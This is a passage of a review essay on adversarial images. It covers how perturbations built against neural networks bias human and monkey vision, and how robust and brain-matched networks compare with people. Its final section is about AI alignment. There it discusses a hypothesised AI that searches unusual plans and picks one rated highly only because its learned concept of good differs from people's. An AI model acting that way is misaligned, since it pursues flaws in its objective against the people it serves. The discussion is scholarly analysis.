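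Few of these pictures were photographs with faint changes. Among the closest to that were 100 handwritten digits with some pixels altered. People guessed the network's wrong answer for these digits 16% of the time, where chance would give 11%. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the wrong label for a photograph with tiny changes all over it. They suspected that the eye can't register such changes, some of which are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues replied that poor eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also fail after changes that people see easily, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

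### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people register changes of the size that fools networks. In this experiment, they showed 389 people two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, both pictures might show the same omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. The largest change to any colour value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

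Even when the change was only 2 levels, people chose the picture altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias grew with the size of the change and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points over the four sizes. A network that the attackers hadn't used to make the pictures made the choice they intended 85.3% of the time.

A bias this small could have many trivial causes, but the design rules out the most obvious one, a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture. People's choices between the same two pictures depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, whereas such a preference would have favored the same picture for either question. In another experiment, with 396 people, the second picture carried a mirror image of the perturbation, and the average bias was again 5 to 7 points.

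Ilyas and colleagues left open whether people fail to register the faint patterns or register them and give them little weight. The experiment partly answers this by showing that at least some of these changes get through the eye and influence people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite brain scans by Han and others in which the early visual cortex represented adversarial perturbations differently from ordinary noise.

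Adversarial perturbations may bias people's choices partly by slightly changing outlines, which people already use to recognise things. Veerabadran and colleagues compared adversarial images made with convolutional networks and with vision transformers. People more often judged the transformer images to be closer to the target category, and the perturbations in those images followed edges in the photograph more closely. The link between edges and people's choices was weak, with a correlation of 0.16.

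### Why a biased choice is not a misrecognition

Someone who picks the more cat-like of two omelette pictures can still see both as omelettes. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. People also made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures, even when pixel values were altered by up to 16 levels.

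A simple model of choice shows how both results can be true. Suppose each picture gives a person some evidence for "cat", which varies randomly from one look to the next with a typical variation of 1. The person picks whichever picture gives more. If the attack adds an amount *a* to one picture's evidence, the probability of choosing that picture is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

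where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. A probability of 52% corresponds to an *a* of about 0.07, so the attack's contribution is about a fourteenth of the random variation.

Now suppose the same person has to name the picture, and the evidence for "omelette" is normally 5 units stronger than the evidence for "cat". If both vary equally, the person would say "cat" about once in 4,900 looks. Adding 0.07 units to the evidence for "cat" raises this to about once in 4,100. When the person instead compares two nearly identical pictures, both look about equally like an omelette, so the comparison can detect an influence that would almost never change the name.

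The same calculation gives an *a* of about 1.5 for the network's 85.3%, roughly 21 times the human figure. The comparison is rough because a network responds the same way each time it sees a picture, so its 85.3% reflects differences between pictures.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 and the 2023 experiments, took the result as a warning in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. Sohl-Dickstein fears that AI will allow far stronger manipulation of people through video, sound and text tailored to one person. The experiments show that a computed change can bias people in a chosen direction without their noticing. But the measured effect is too weak to change what people say they see, so the experiments give little idea of how strong such an effect could become.

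### Attacks guided by recordings from monkeys

Researchers can get closer to equal access by recording from a brain, building a model of the recorded neurons and attacking the model. Most of this work uses monkeys and focuses on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, typically by changing the images by 14 to 28 levels. They showed the pictures to two monkeys for 100 milliseconds and to people for 1.5 seconds. Changes computed to fool 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect on the monkeys' neurons or on people's answers, even at the largest size.

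Yuan and colleagues had more success with a model fitted to 22 of the monkeys' neurons. With the largest changes, 19% of the pictures it produced made the recorded neurons respond as if to a monkey face. The figure was 21% for a program that learns to translate one kind of picture into another, and 10% for blending in the most similar monkey face. The translation program's changes still worked on 16% of pictures when applied upside down, so the neurons may partly have responded to visible pieces of a monkey's face.

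Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, used much smaller changes and kept improving the attack. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT, each of which picks up several neurons. For six days they computed images against a model of these sites, showed the images to the monkey and used its responses to correct the model. They measured a site's sensitivity to changes of size ε as

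$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|\,r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\,\big|\Big]$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the site's response, σᵢ is how much that response normally varies from picture to picture, and the average runs over many photographs. The same formula works for a unit in a network, where researchers can search for the maximum directly. With a monkey, they can only show images chosen using their model, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound. Between the second and the sixth day, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew by a factor of 2.7, simply because the model had improved.

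The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, even though the attack on the monkey was weaker. A typical change of about 2.6 levels was enough to make an average site respond as strongly to its least preferred category, such as dogs, as it normally did to its favourite. At 6.6 levels, the average response was well above the average for the favourite category. In a separate test, 50 people tried to spot the smallest changes, of about 0.7 levels, and were right 51% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

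Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems robust although its parts are not. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox. If many neurons together represent a category, an attack can greatly change one neuron's response while hardly altering the overall pattern. A system can therefore be robust even if its units are not, and robust units don't guarantee a robust system. Their logic is right, but they only assume that the images didn't fool the monkey. It was looking at a fixed point on the screen, and Guo and colleagues didn't ask it to identify anything.

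Changing the activity of a whole group of neurons at once would be a better test of that reply. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) did this for about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. They tried to move the group's activity in a chosen direction and leave the rest unchanged. The intended change averaged 2.7 times the normal variation between pictures, and was about two and a half times the size of the unintended change. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers.

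Ten sites are still very few in an area with around ten million neurons, and this experiment didn't test what the monkeys perceived either. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, an attacker could change a lot of neural activity without changing what the animal sees. The evidence for human brains is less direct. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) attacks models fitted to scans of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, but describes the effect of such images on the brain itself as unknown.

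### Images that change what people report

The largest effects on people's answers come from images made with adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing, and had people choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The study had 119 participants.

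With typical changes of up to 20 levels, images made using the ordinary network had almost no effect. Images made using an adversarially trained one changed people's answers about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Partly blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes".

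This result suggests that earlier changes of the same size had little effect on people only because they came from networks whose gradients were a poor guide to human vision, since changes made with a better guide did work. Networks can likewise seem robust to a weak attack and then fail under a stronger one, so the robustness measured in people, as in networks, is only an upper bound on their true robustness.

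It is less clear that the altered pictures *fooled* anyone. Gaziv and colleagues allow changes of up to 30 units, and give the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs as 130. Since these distances add up as squares, that budget would allow (30/130)², or about 5%, of a photograph to be replaced with part of another. This is a patch of 52 by 52 pixels, easily large enough to show a small, recognisable animal. Guo and colleagues had warned that above a budget of about 20, anyone can change people's answers by pasting in an object, without using a model. A pasted object would have been a stronger baseline for the networks' images than a blend of whole photographs.

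The effect also hardly changed when people saw the picture for 800 milliseconds instead of 100. Mistakes caused by hurry should become rarer with more time, so this suggests that many of the pictures had come to look like something else. In that case, a person who says "bird" is describing the picture correctly, and the original label is no longer correct.

Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem at 8 levels in a small study of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team named about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the images invalid. People would do much better on an average attacked photograph, because these images are tiny and were selected for having fooled the network.

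The main results look like this on a common scale, with sizes in levels out of 255:

| Experiment | Attacked system | Viewers and viewing time | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks | 38 people, 63–71 ms | up to 32 | More mistakes than with the flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several ordinary networks | 389 people, no limit | up to 2 | 52% choose as the attack intends (chance 50%) |
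| Guo and colleagues | Model of monkey neurons | One monkey, 100 ms | 2.6 on average | Sites respond to their least preferred category as to their favourite |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One ordinary network | People, 200 ms | up to 20 | Almost no change in the name |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | People, 200 ms | up to 20 | About 90% no longer give the original name |

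Adversarial images made with ordinary networks biased people's choices at 2 levels in one experiment but had almost no effect at 20 levels in another. The two results are compatible because asking people to choose between two versions of a picture reveals influences far too weak to change what they call it.

### How robust people are

One can argue that people are simply robust, because none of these experiments made people misname a clearly visible photograph by changing it in a way they couldn't see. Changes of 2 levels had tiny effects, and the changes that had large effects visibly altered the picture.

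Attackers' greater access to networks than to people doesn't explain the whole gap between the two. In Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison, the attackers made the pictures without using the test network, so it faced a transferred attack, as people did. It still followed the attack 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. But networks resemble one another in their design and training pictures, which helps attacks transfer between them. People are less similar to the networks used to make the pictures, so part of the gap may reflect that difference rather than greater robustness.

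Gaziv and colleagues made a comparison fairer to the networks by testing the adversarially trained network's images on a second network trained in the same way. They found that the images had to be changed about twice as much to have the same effect on people. By that measure people are moderately more robust than these networks, but the second network was again more similar to the attacked network than people are.

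People might also have weaknesses that nobody has found. Better models have repeatedly produced stronger effects on monkeys' neurons and on people's answers. Another reason to expect more weaknesses is a mathematical argument by Ford and others, cited by Veerabadran and colleagues, that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on noisy pictures.

Suppose, for example, that bell-curve noise typically changes each colour value of a photograph by 20 levels, and that people misname 1% of the noisy versions. A theorem about high-dimensional spaces then implies that at least half of all the noisy versions differ from a misnamed one by a typical amount of at most 0.12 levels per colour value.

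However, the theorem assumes that the same picture always gets the same answer, and people's answers vary from one look to the next. Just across the border between two categories, people might give the wrong name 51% of the time instead of 49%. That would meet the theorem's definition of an adversarial example, but it is a much smaller change than a network switching from "dog" to "cat" with high confidence. The argument therefore makes it likely that people have adversarial examples in a technical sense, but it doesn't show that dramatic ones are likely.

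The evidence best supports a view between these two: people and networks share some sensitivities, which show up weakly with small perturbations and strongly with larger ones. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) also reports that people disagree about digits generated on the border between two of a network's categories, and it then fits models to individual people's answers. Such models could eventually give an attacker a better guide to one person's vision than a general-purpose network can.

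Sharing some of a network's sensitivities is much less than sharing its categories. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial images can carry over to people even when the two systems correspond only in part. Adversarial training made these networks useful, but that doesn't mean people become robust the same way, and Gaziv and colleagues explicitly don't claim that they do.

### Feedback, eye movements and repeated looks

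The biggest difference between the experiments and everyday vision is that viewers see each picture only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues chose short viewing times partly because the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. A short look should limit that feedback and make the brain behave more like a classifier without any. If feedback corrects the errors an attack causes, people should make fewer of them when they can look for longer.

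There is little evidence that longer viewing, and the feedback it allows, protects people from these perturbations. With unlimited time, people still made 4.6 percentage points more mistakes on aligned than on flipped perturbations of cats and dogs, which is within the range for brief viewing. The bias at 2 levels also appeared with no time limit. Gaziv and colleagues' longer viewing times didn't help either, although feedback is unlikely to help people see a dog in a picture that now looks like a bird. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several experiments in which feedback or sideways connections made networks more robust.

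Eye movements could protect people in another way. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, so every glance gives the brain a different mixture of sharp and blurred regions. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values across the whole picture may lose its effect under these conditions. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes that people learn to ignore fine texture because they constantly see the world at several levels of sharpness.

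Experiments on networks partly support this idea. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that sampling a picture unevenly, as the retina does, and filtering it at several scales made networks more robust to small perturbations but not to large ones. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) tested two networks that take several glimpses of a picture from different points, and found them two to three times as robust as a standard network. It used only black-box attacks, which are made without access to the glimpsing network. An attacker who could calculate how changing the picture affects each glimpse might find a change that works for all of them.

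Gaziv and colleagues' 2025 experiment with monkeys comes closest to testing how eye movements affect an attack on a brain. They cut each of twelve scenes into eight views and showed them one after another for about 180 milliseconds each, to imitate a series of glances. The attack changed the neurons' activity by 2.9 times the normal variation, about as much as the 3.2 times it produced with separate pictures. But the researchers computed a new perturbation for every view, which someone altering a printed photograph can't do because the same perturbation has to work wherever the viewer looks.

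Children are born with eyes that move and a cortex with many feedback connections, although experience tunes both. If these features provide much of people's protection against adversarial images, a network could learn from the same sights and labels as a child and still be easy to fool.

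## Whether networks made resistant to attack categorise as people do

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool without copying anything about how children learn. Even if networks are vulnerable because they learn differently from people, removing much of that vulnerability doesn't necessarily make them classify pictures more as people do. A robust network keeps the label "cat" when someone changes a cat photograph by less than a set amount. To share the human category, it must also stop applying that label where people see no cat, and classify pictures that are nothing like its training photographs as people do. Adversarial training acts only on the labels the network gives to pictures close to those photographs.

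### Gradients that look like something

Tsipras and others displayed the gradients on the pixels as pictures in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), which Reznik and colleagues cite. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks tended to follow the outlines of objects.

Zack M. Davis describes a similar effect in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier resisted attacks until the budget for altering the image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, reached about 4. At that size, the attack made changes that people can read, removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. A budget of 4 can turn 16 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, enough to erase or add a short piece of a stroke. Some of the altered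 digits still had speckles that mean nothing to people.

In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to alter photographs in ways that changed what people reported seeing, which supports the same conclusion. All of this evidence concerns which changes to an image most easily alter a robust network's answer, and it gives less information about the point at which the network stops classifying an image as a cat.

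### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look exactly the same colour, because they excite the colour-sensitive cells of the eye equally. Such pairs are called metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks: pictures that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer. They started from random static and followed the gradient to reduce the distance

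$$D(x') = \frac{\lVert f_k(x') - f_k(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_k(x)\rVert}$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *x′* is the picture being adjusted, and *f*ₖ is the activity in layer *k*. These networks have no feedback, so later layers receive only the output of layer *k*. If both pictures produce the same activity in layer *k*, they also produce the same activity in every later layer, and the network gives them the same label.

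People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network discards only differences that people also ignore when naming things, people should be able to name all its metamers. People could name metamers from the early layers of ten ordinary image classifiers but did little better than chance with those from the last layers, many of which looked like static. Results were similar for two networks trained to recognise speech, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

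Training on labels does not explain this mismatch. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from the late layers of four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, were also mostly unrecognisable to people. A preference for texture does not explain it either, because metamers from networks trained on photographs with altered textures were no more recognisable than those from ordinary networks.

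Adversarial training made metamers from every image network tested clearly more recognisable to people, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised metamers from late layers much less often than photographs.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two altered versions of AlexNet. One smooths its internal signals before discarding part of them, and the other has a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but the smoothing network's metamers were much more recognisable. Adversarial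 training makes metamers more recognisable, but the robustness it produces does not seem to be the reason.

Other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers too, and those they did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that affect recognition by both people and other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. Its metamers became natural-looking and recognisable when they had to match several networks at once, presumably because each network was sensitive to differences that the others missed.

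Metamers made from static are only some of the pictures that a network responds to in the same way. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find pictures that differ greatly from a photograph but preserve a network's response to it. When the pictures were matched to late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised them far better than they recognised metamers. Very different pictures that still show a dog can therefore produce the same late-layer response as a dog photograph. The unrecognisable metamers are still a mismatch between the network and people, but they are not typical of all the pictures that produce the same response.

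People might also have blind spots that other systems don't share. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have them, because changes to the training and design of networks removed many of theirs.

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Researchers can also use brain recordings to compare robust and ordinary networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from face-selective areas of a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. Using responses to 800 photographs, they fitted two models, one built on an ordinary network and the other on an adversarially trained version of it. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

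The next day Prince and colleagues tried to control the same neurons. For each of the five most reliable recording sites, they altered ten photographs in 11 steps, with each step meant to produce a particular level of response. The correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.855 with the robust network and 0.470 with the ordinary one. In a second monkey the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. They also made pictures for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions were positively correlated with the neurons' responses.

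Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a larger study by the same group, which used five monkeys and ten networks. It found that pictures altered using adversarially trained networks of two designs consistently changed neurons' responses as intended. These pictures emphasised shape, while those from the other networks emphasised texture. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* found a related difference in models fitted to human brain scans. The models predicted responses about equally well, but small perturbations changed the predictions much more in models built on ordinary networks than in models built on resistant ones.

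A model can predict a neuron's responses well but control them badly. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a weighted sum. Suppose a neuron responds only to an outline, which varies by about 1 unit from one photograph to the next. A fitted model correctly gives the outline a weight of 1, but also gives a weight of 3 to a fine pattern that varies by only 0.01 units. On photographs, the pattern hardly affects the model's predictions, and their correlation with the neuron's responses stays above 0.999.

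To raise the neuron's response, the model increases each feature in proportion to its weight, outline by 1 unit and pattern by 3. It predicts a rise of 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 units, but the response rises by only 1. The mistaken weight on pattern had little effect on the model's predictions for the photographs because the pattern hardly varied in them.

The control experiments are good evidence that adversarial training makes some internal features more like those in a primate's brain. But a model can control five sites in a face area without using the same categories as the monkey or a person.

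### Making two networks disagree

Ordinary photographs are poor material for comparing categories, because accurate networks nearly always agree about them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images on which two networks confidently disagree. If network A should see category *a* and network B should see category *b*, a simple score for an image is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x)\,\}$$

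The score is high only when both probabilities are high. A person can't agree with both networks, so any answer counts against at least one of them. Unlike an ordinary attack, the method doesn't need to limit the size of the perturbation to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, because a person supplies the label afterwards.

Golan and colleagues had 30 people judge ordinary digits and 720 controversial ones, which were made so that two models would classify them differently, and had 60 people judge small colour pictures. When the two models were both ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people. The models that best predicted people's judgements had learned something about what images of each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. For digits, the best model was fully generative, meaning that it estimated how likely an image would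 be if it were a 3, a 7 and so on. For colour pictures, the best model combined generative and ordinary training.

The adversarially trained networks ranked second at predicting people's judgements of the colour pictures, and on the controversial pictures alone they did not differ significantly from the best model, which was encouraging for robust training. But no model predicted people's judgements as well as other people's judgements did. Images made so that robust networks would disagree were often unrecognisable, so it was hard to tell whether the networks misplaced the boundary between two kinds of object or had never learned to reject things that are not objects.

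### A test with four robust ImageNet networks

In November 2026, Reznik, Golan and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by searching for pictures with visible objects. They used BigGAN, a network trained to turn random numbers and a chosen category into a realistic picture. Their search adjusted 128 of these numbers and the balance between two categories, rather than altering pixels, so every candidate picture came from BigGAN.

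The search looked for pictures that different classifiers would label differently, for example "lion" by one and "race car" by another. In each of up to 500 rounds, it generated 22 pictures, scored them by the probability each classifier gave to its assigned answer, and moved towards the kinds that scored best. It used only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients.

The study used four adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. These form six pairs, and with eight categories there are 56 ways for a pair to give two different answers. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of pair and answers, 1,008 in total (6 × 56 × 3). Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two categories and rated themselves certain, hesitating or guessing.

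| Prediction of one person's choice | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Four robust networks, on pictures made using them | 48.6–51.3 |
| The same four, on pictures made using the other three | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3 |
| One other person, average | 81.3 |
| Majority of the nine other people | 85.0–86.8 |

Pictures that people found confusing do not explain the four networks' low scores. Where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's majority choice was right about 93% of the time. On a measure that also counted confidence, the two convolutional networks showed a weak but real correspondence with people.

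### What the selection of pictures does to the score

The four networks' scores had to average about 50%, whatever people answered. The two networks used to make each picture gave opposite answers to it, so a person's choice matched exactly one of them. The average for any pair is therefore 50%, and the four scores in the experiment do average 50.0%. Two nearly perfect networks would also average 50% on such pictures. If each disagreed with people about one picture in a million, a search for disagreements between the networks would find those pictures and leave out the rest.

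The average therefore doesn't show how often robust networks disagree with people. Only the split between the networks' scores could have varied. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four networks, with realistic variation added, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own pictures, which would have left the other three averaging about 38%. In the real experiment, no network stood out, and all four made confident mistakes on the pictures.

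The 17 other networks give a better idea of how general the problem is, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or choose the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than another person did. The best reached 73.2%. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, but the more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more. With only 17 networks, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

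This comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the networks. The 17 were trained on the same kind of photographs as the four, and to resist the same kind of attack, so pictures the four disagreed on were likely to be difficult for the 17 too. Nobody chose pictures that people disagree on, but a search with equal access to two people's brains might find some on which they confidently disagree, and each pair of people would then average 50%. The experiment does show that robust networks and people put some clearly recognisable pictures in different categories.

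The result is compatible with robust networks' better metamers and better control of neurons, because these networks can share some important features with primate vision yet combine those features into different categories. Adversarial training provides no examples of how to sort a strange object halfway between a lion and a race car. Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative training might help, since it teaches a network what whole images of a category look like. They cite work in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators made errors much like people's. Nobody has yet run this test on such classifiers at ImageNet scale.

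### Networks fitted to brain responses

The reverse experiment is to make a network's internal activity more like a brain's and test whether the network becomes harder to fool. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained both to name 50 categories and to match human brain scans. The training pushed the network's last layer before the category scores towards the activity in one of seven visual areas as people looked at pictures.

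Networks trained to match brain scans resisted attacks better than one with ordinary training. The gain was larger when the scans came from later visual areas, which have more to do with whole objects, than when they came from the primary visual cortex. Training worked less well with random signals, or with the scans shuffled so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. The shuffled scans contain the same activity as the real ones, so the advantage must depend on how the brain's responses relate to particular pictures.

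Work with monkeys is consistent with this. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes an experiment in which matching a network to the inferior temporal cortex made the network more robust and its behaviour more like people's. *Monkey upload* matches networks to several stages of a monkey's visual system, partly because the primary visual cortex responds mainly to simple edges and bars and is sensitive to slight changes in the image.

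The size of the gain is harder to compare with that of other defences. Shao and colleagues reported the improvement over an ordinary network, averaged over perturbation sizes from 1/255 to 7/255. They tested the networks with projected gradient descent rather than AutoAttack, so the results cannot be compared directly with the leading scores on RobustBench. The experiments show that brain data can make a network somewhat more robust, but they do not show that it can make a network as robust as people are.

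### Coarse and fine detail

One suggested reason for the gain is that matching a brain teaches a network to ignore fine detail. Fineness of detail is usually measured by spatial frequency, the number of light-and-dark cycles that fit across the picture, and finer detail has a higher frequency. Other research had found that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band of frequencies, 28 to 56 cycles per picture, called the "human channel".

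Shao and colleagues used attacks to measure which frequencies each network relied on. An attacker who can change an image only by a limited amount makes most of that change at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, so the researchers split successful perturbations into frequencies and compared the strength of each. Networks matched to later brain areas relied more on the lowest frequencies and on the human channel, and less on the finest detail. Across the networks, reliance on the human channel correlated with the gain in robustness at 0.98.

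Because a correlation that high suggests a causal link, the researchers tested for one by changing the training pictures. In 30% or 50% of the pictures, they kept one frequency band intact and randomly shifted the waves in all the others, which destroys the structure there without changing the strength of each wave. The networks came to rely on the intact band, but the more strongly they were pushed towards the human channel, the less robust they became. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, although it changed the networks' frequency preferences far more than brain data had. Favouring both bands also reduced robustness.

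None of these networks became nearly as similar to the brain as those trained on scans. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency preference is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They suspect the protection comes from how the brain arranges objects relative to one another, with each category compact and easy to separate from the others, but they did not test that idea in this experiment.

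### From pictures to concepts and values

Some people who worry about advanced AI see a more general danger in these errors. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis considers a network that names birds correctly in nearly every photograph but also accepts many obvious non-birds and rejects some obvious birds. Such a network has learned a near copy of the human concept. A system that learns from examples which actions people consider good could likewise judge almost every ordinary action correctly. But if it searches a huge number of unusual plans for the one it rates highest, it may choose a plan that rates well because its concept of good differs from ours.

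*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and others, uses a simple problem to show that a rule that only approximates the correct one can pass a very large test. The task is to tell whether a point in a space with many dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. One network's rule amounted to a weighted sum of the squared coordinates. The correct rule weights all directions equally, but after training on a million points, most of the network's weights were wrong. It still made no mistakes on 10 million new points, because a random point is spread over so many directions that the errors average out. But someone looking for a mistake can choose a point that lies mostly along a badly weighted direction.

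Davis described a 2018 disagreement about whether networks could be made resistant to attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that realistic amounts of extra computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that classifying every small variation correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view, largely because images made to fool robust networks also changed what people saw.

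There is strong evidence that networks can learn visual concepts that are near copies of people's, and that a deliberate search finds the differences. Metamers, static that a network confidently classifies as a cat, and Reznik and colleagues' pictures all show networks doing well on photographs but responding differently from people to other images. Each run of Reznik and colleagues' search tried at most 11,000 pictures and used no information about the networks' internal workings.

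It is less certain whether more adversarial training would remove the differences. As Christiano predicted, larger networks and more data have made networks more robust to image changes within a fixed limit, though Bartoldson and colleagues found that reaching human performance this way would take an enormous amount of computing. But success within that limit would not constrain how a network classifies images in the rest of the category. The later results also weaken Davis's inference that robust networks see nearly the same animals as we do.

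One commenter on the essay similarly objected that adversarial training requires someone to specify which changes an attacker may make and to know the right answer after each change. Researchers can assume that a tiny change to a photograph does not change its label. No comparable rule exists for plans that might reshape the world, and asking people about each one would be slow. People may also misjudge unusual plans, just as some altered images mislead them. Another commenter doubted that concepts such as "profitable business plan" have boundaries smooth enough for any classifier to be robust, since a slight change to a plan can alter its whole outcome. Davis answered that a complicated boundary can still be learnable.

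Applying these findings about vision to values is an analogy, and no experiment described here tests it. The comparison may be too pessimistic. Most of these networks answer in a single pass. One commenter pointed out that people often handle unfamiliar cases by discussing them and trying things out, and an AI system might do the same. Other commenters expected larger networks to make more human-like mistakes, citing a very large vision transformer with a shape bias of 87%, though one of them added that it would still have adversarial examples.

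Davis also considers a more hopeful analogy, that a system might learn human values without leaving out anything important, just as image generators draw realistic faces although nobody told them that faces have nostrils. A commenter replied that a generator asked for a typical face isn't searching for an extreme case. Trouble is more likely when someone asks for a result that hardly ever occurs in the data. Suppose a model learns from a million recordings of people pressing a video game's buttons at random, none of whom gets past the first opponent. The model may imitate such play very well, but if someone asks it for a winning game, nothing in its training has checked the answer.
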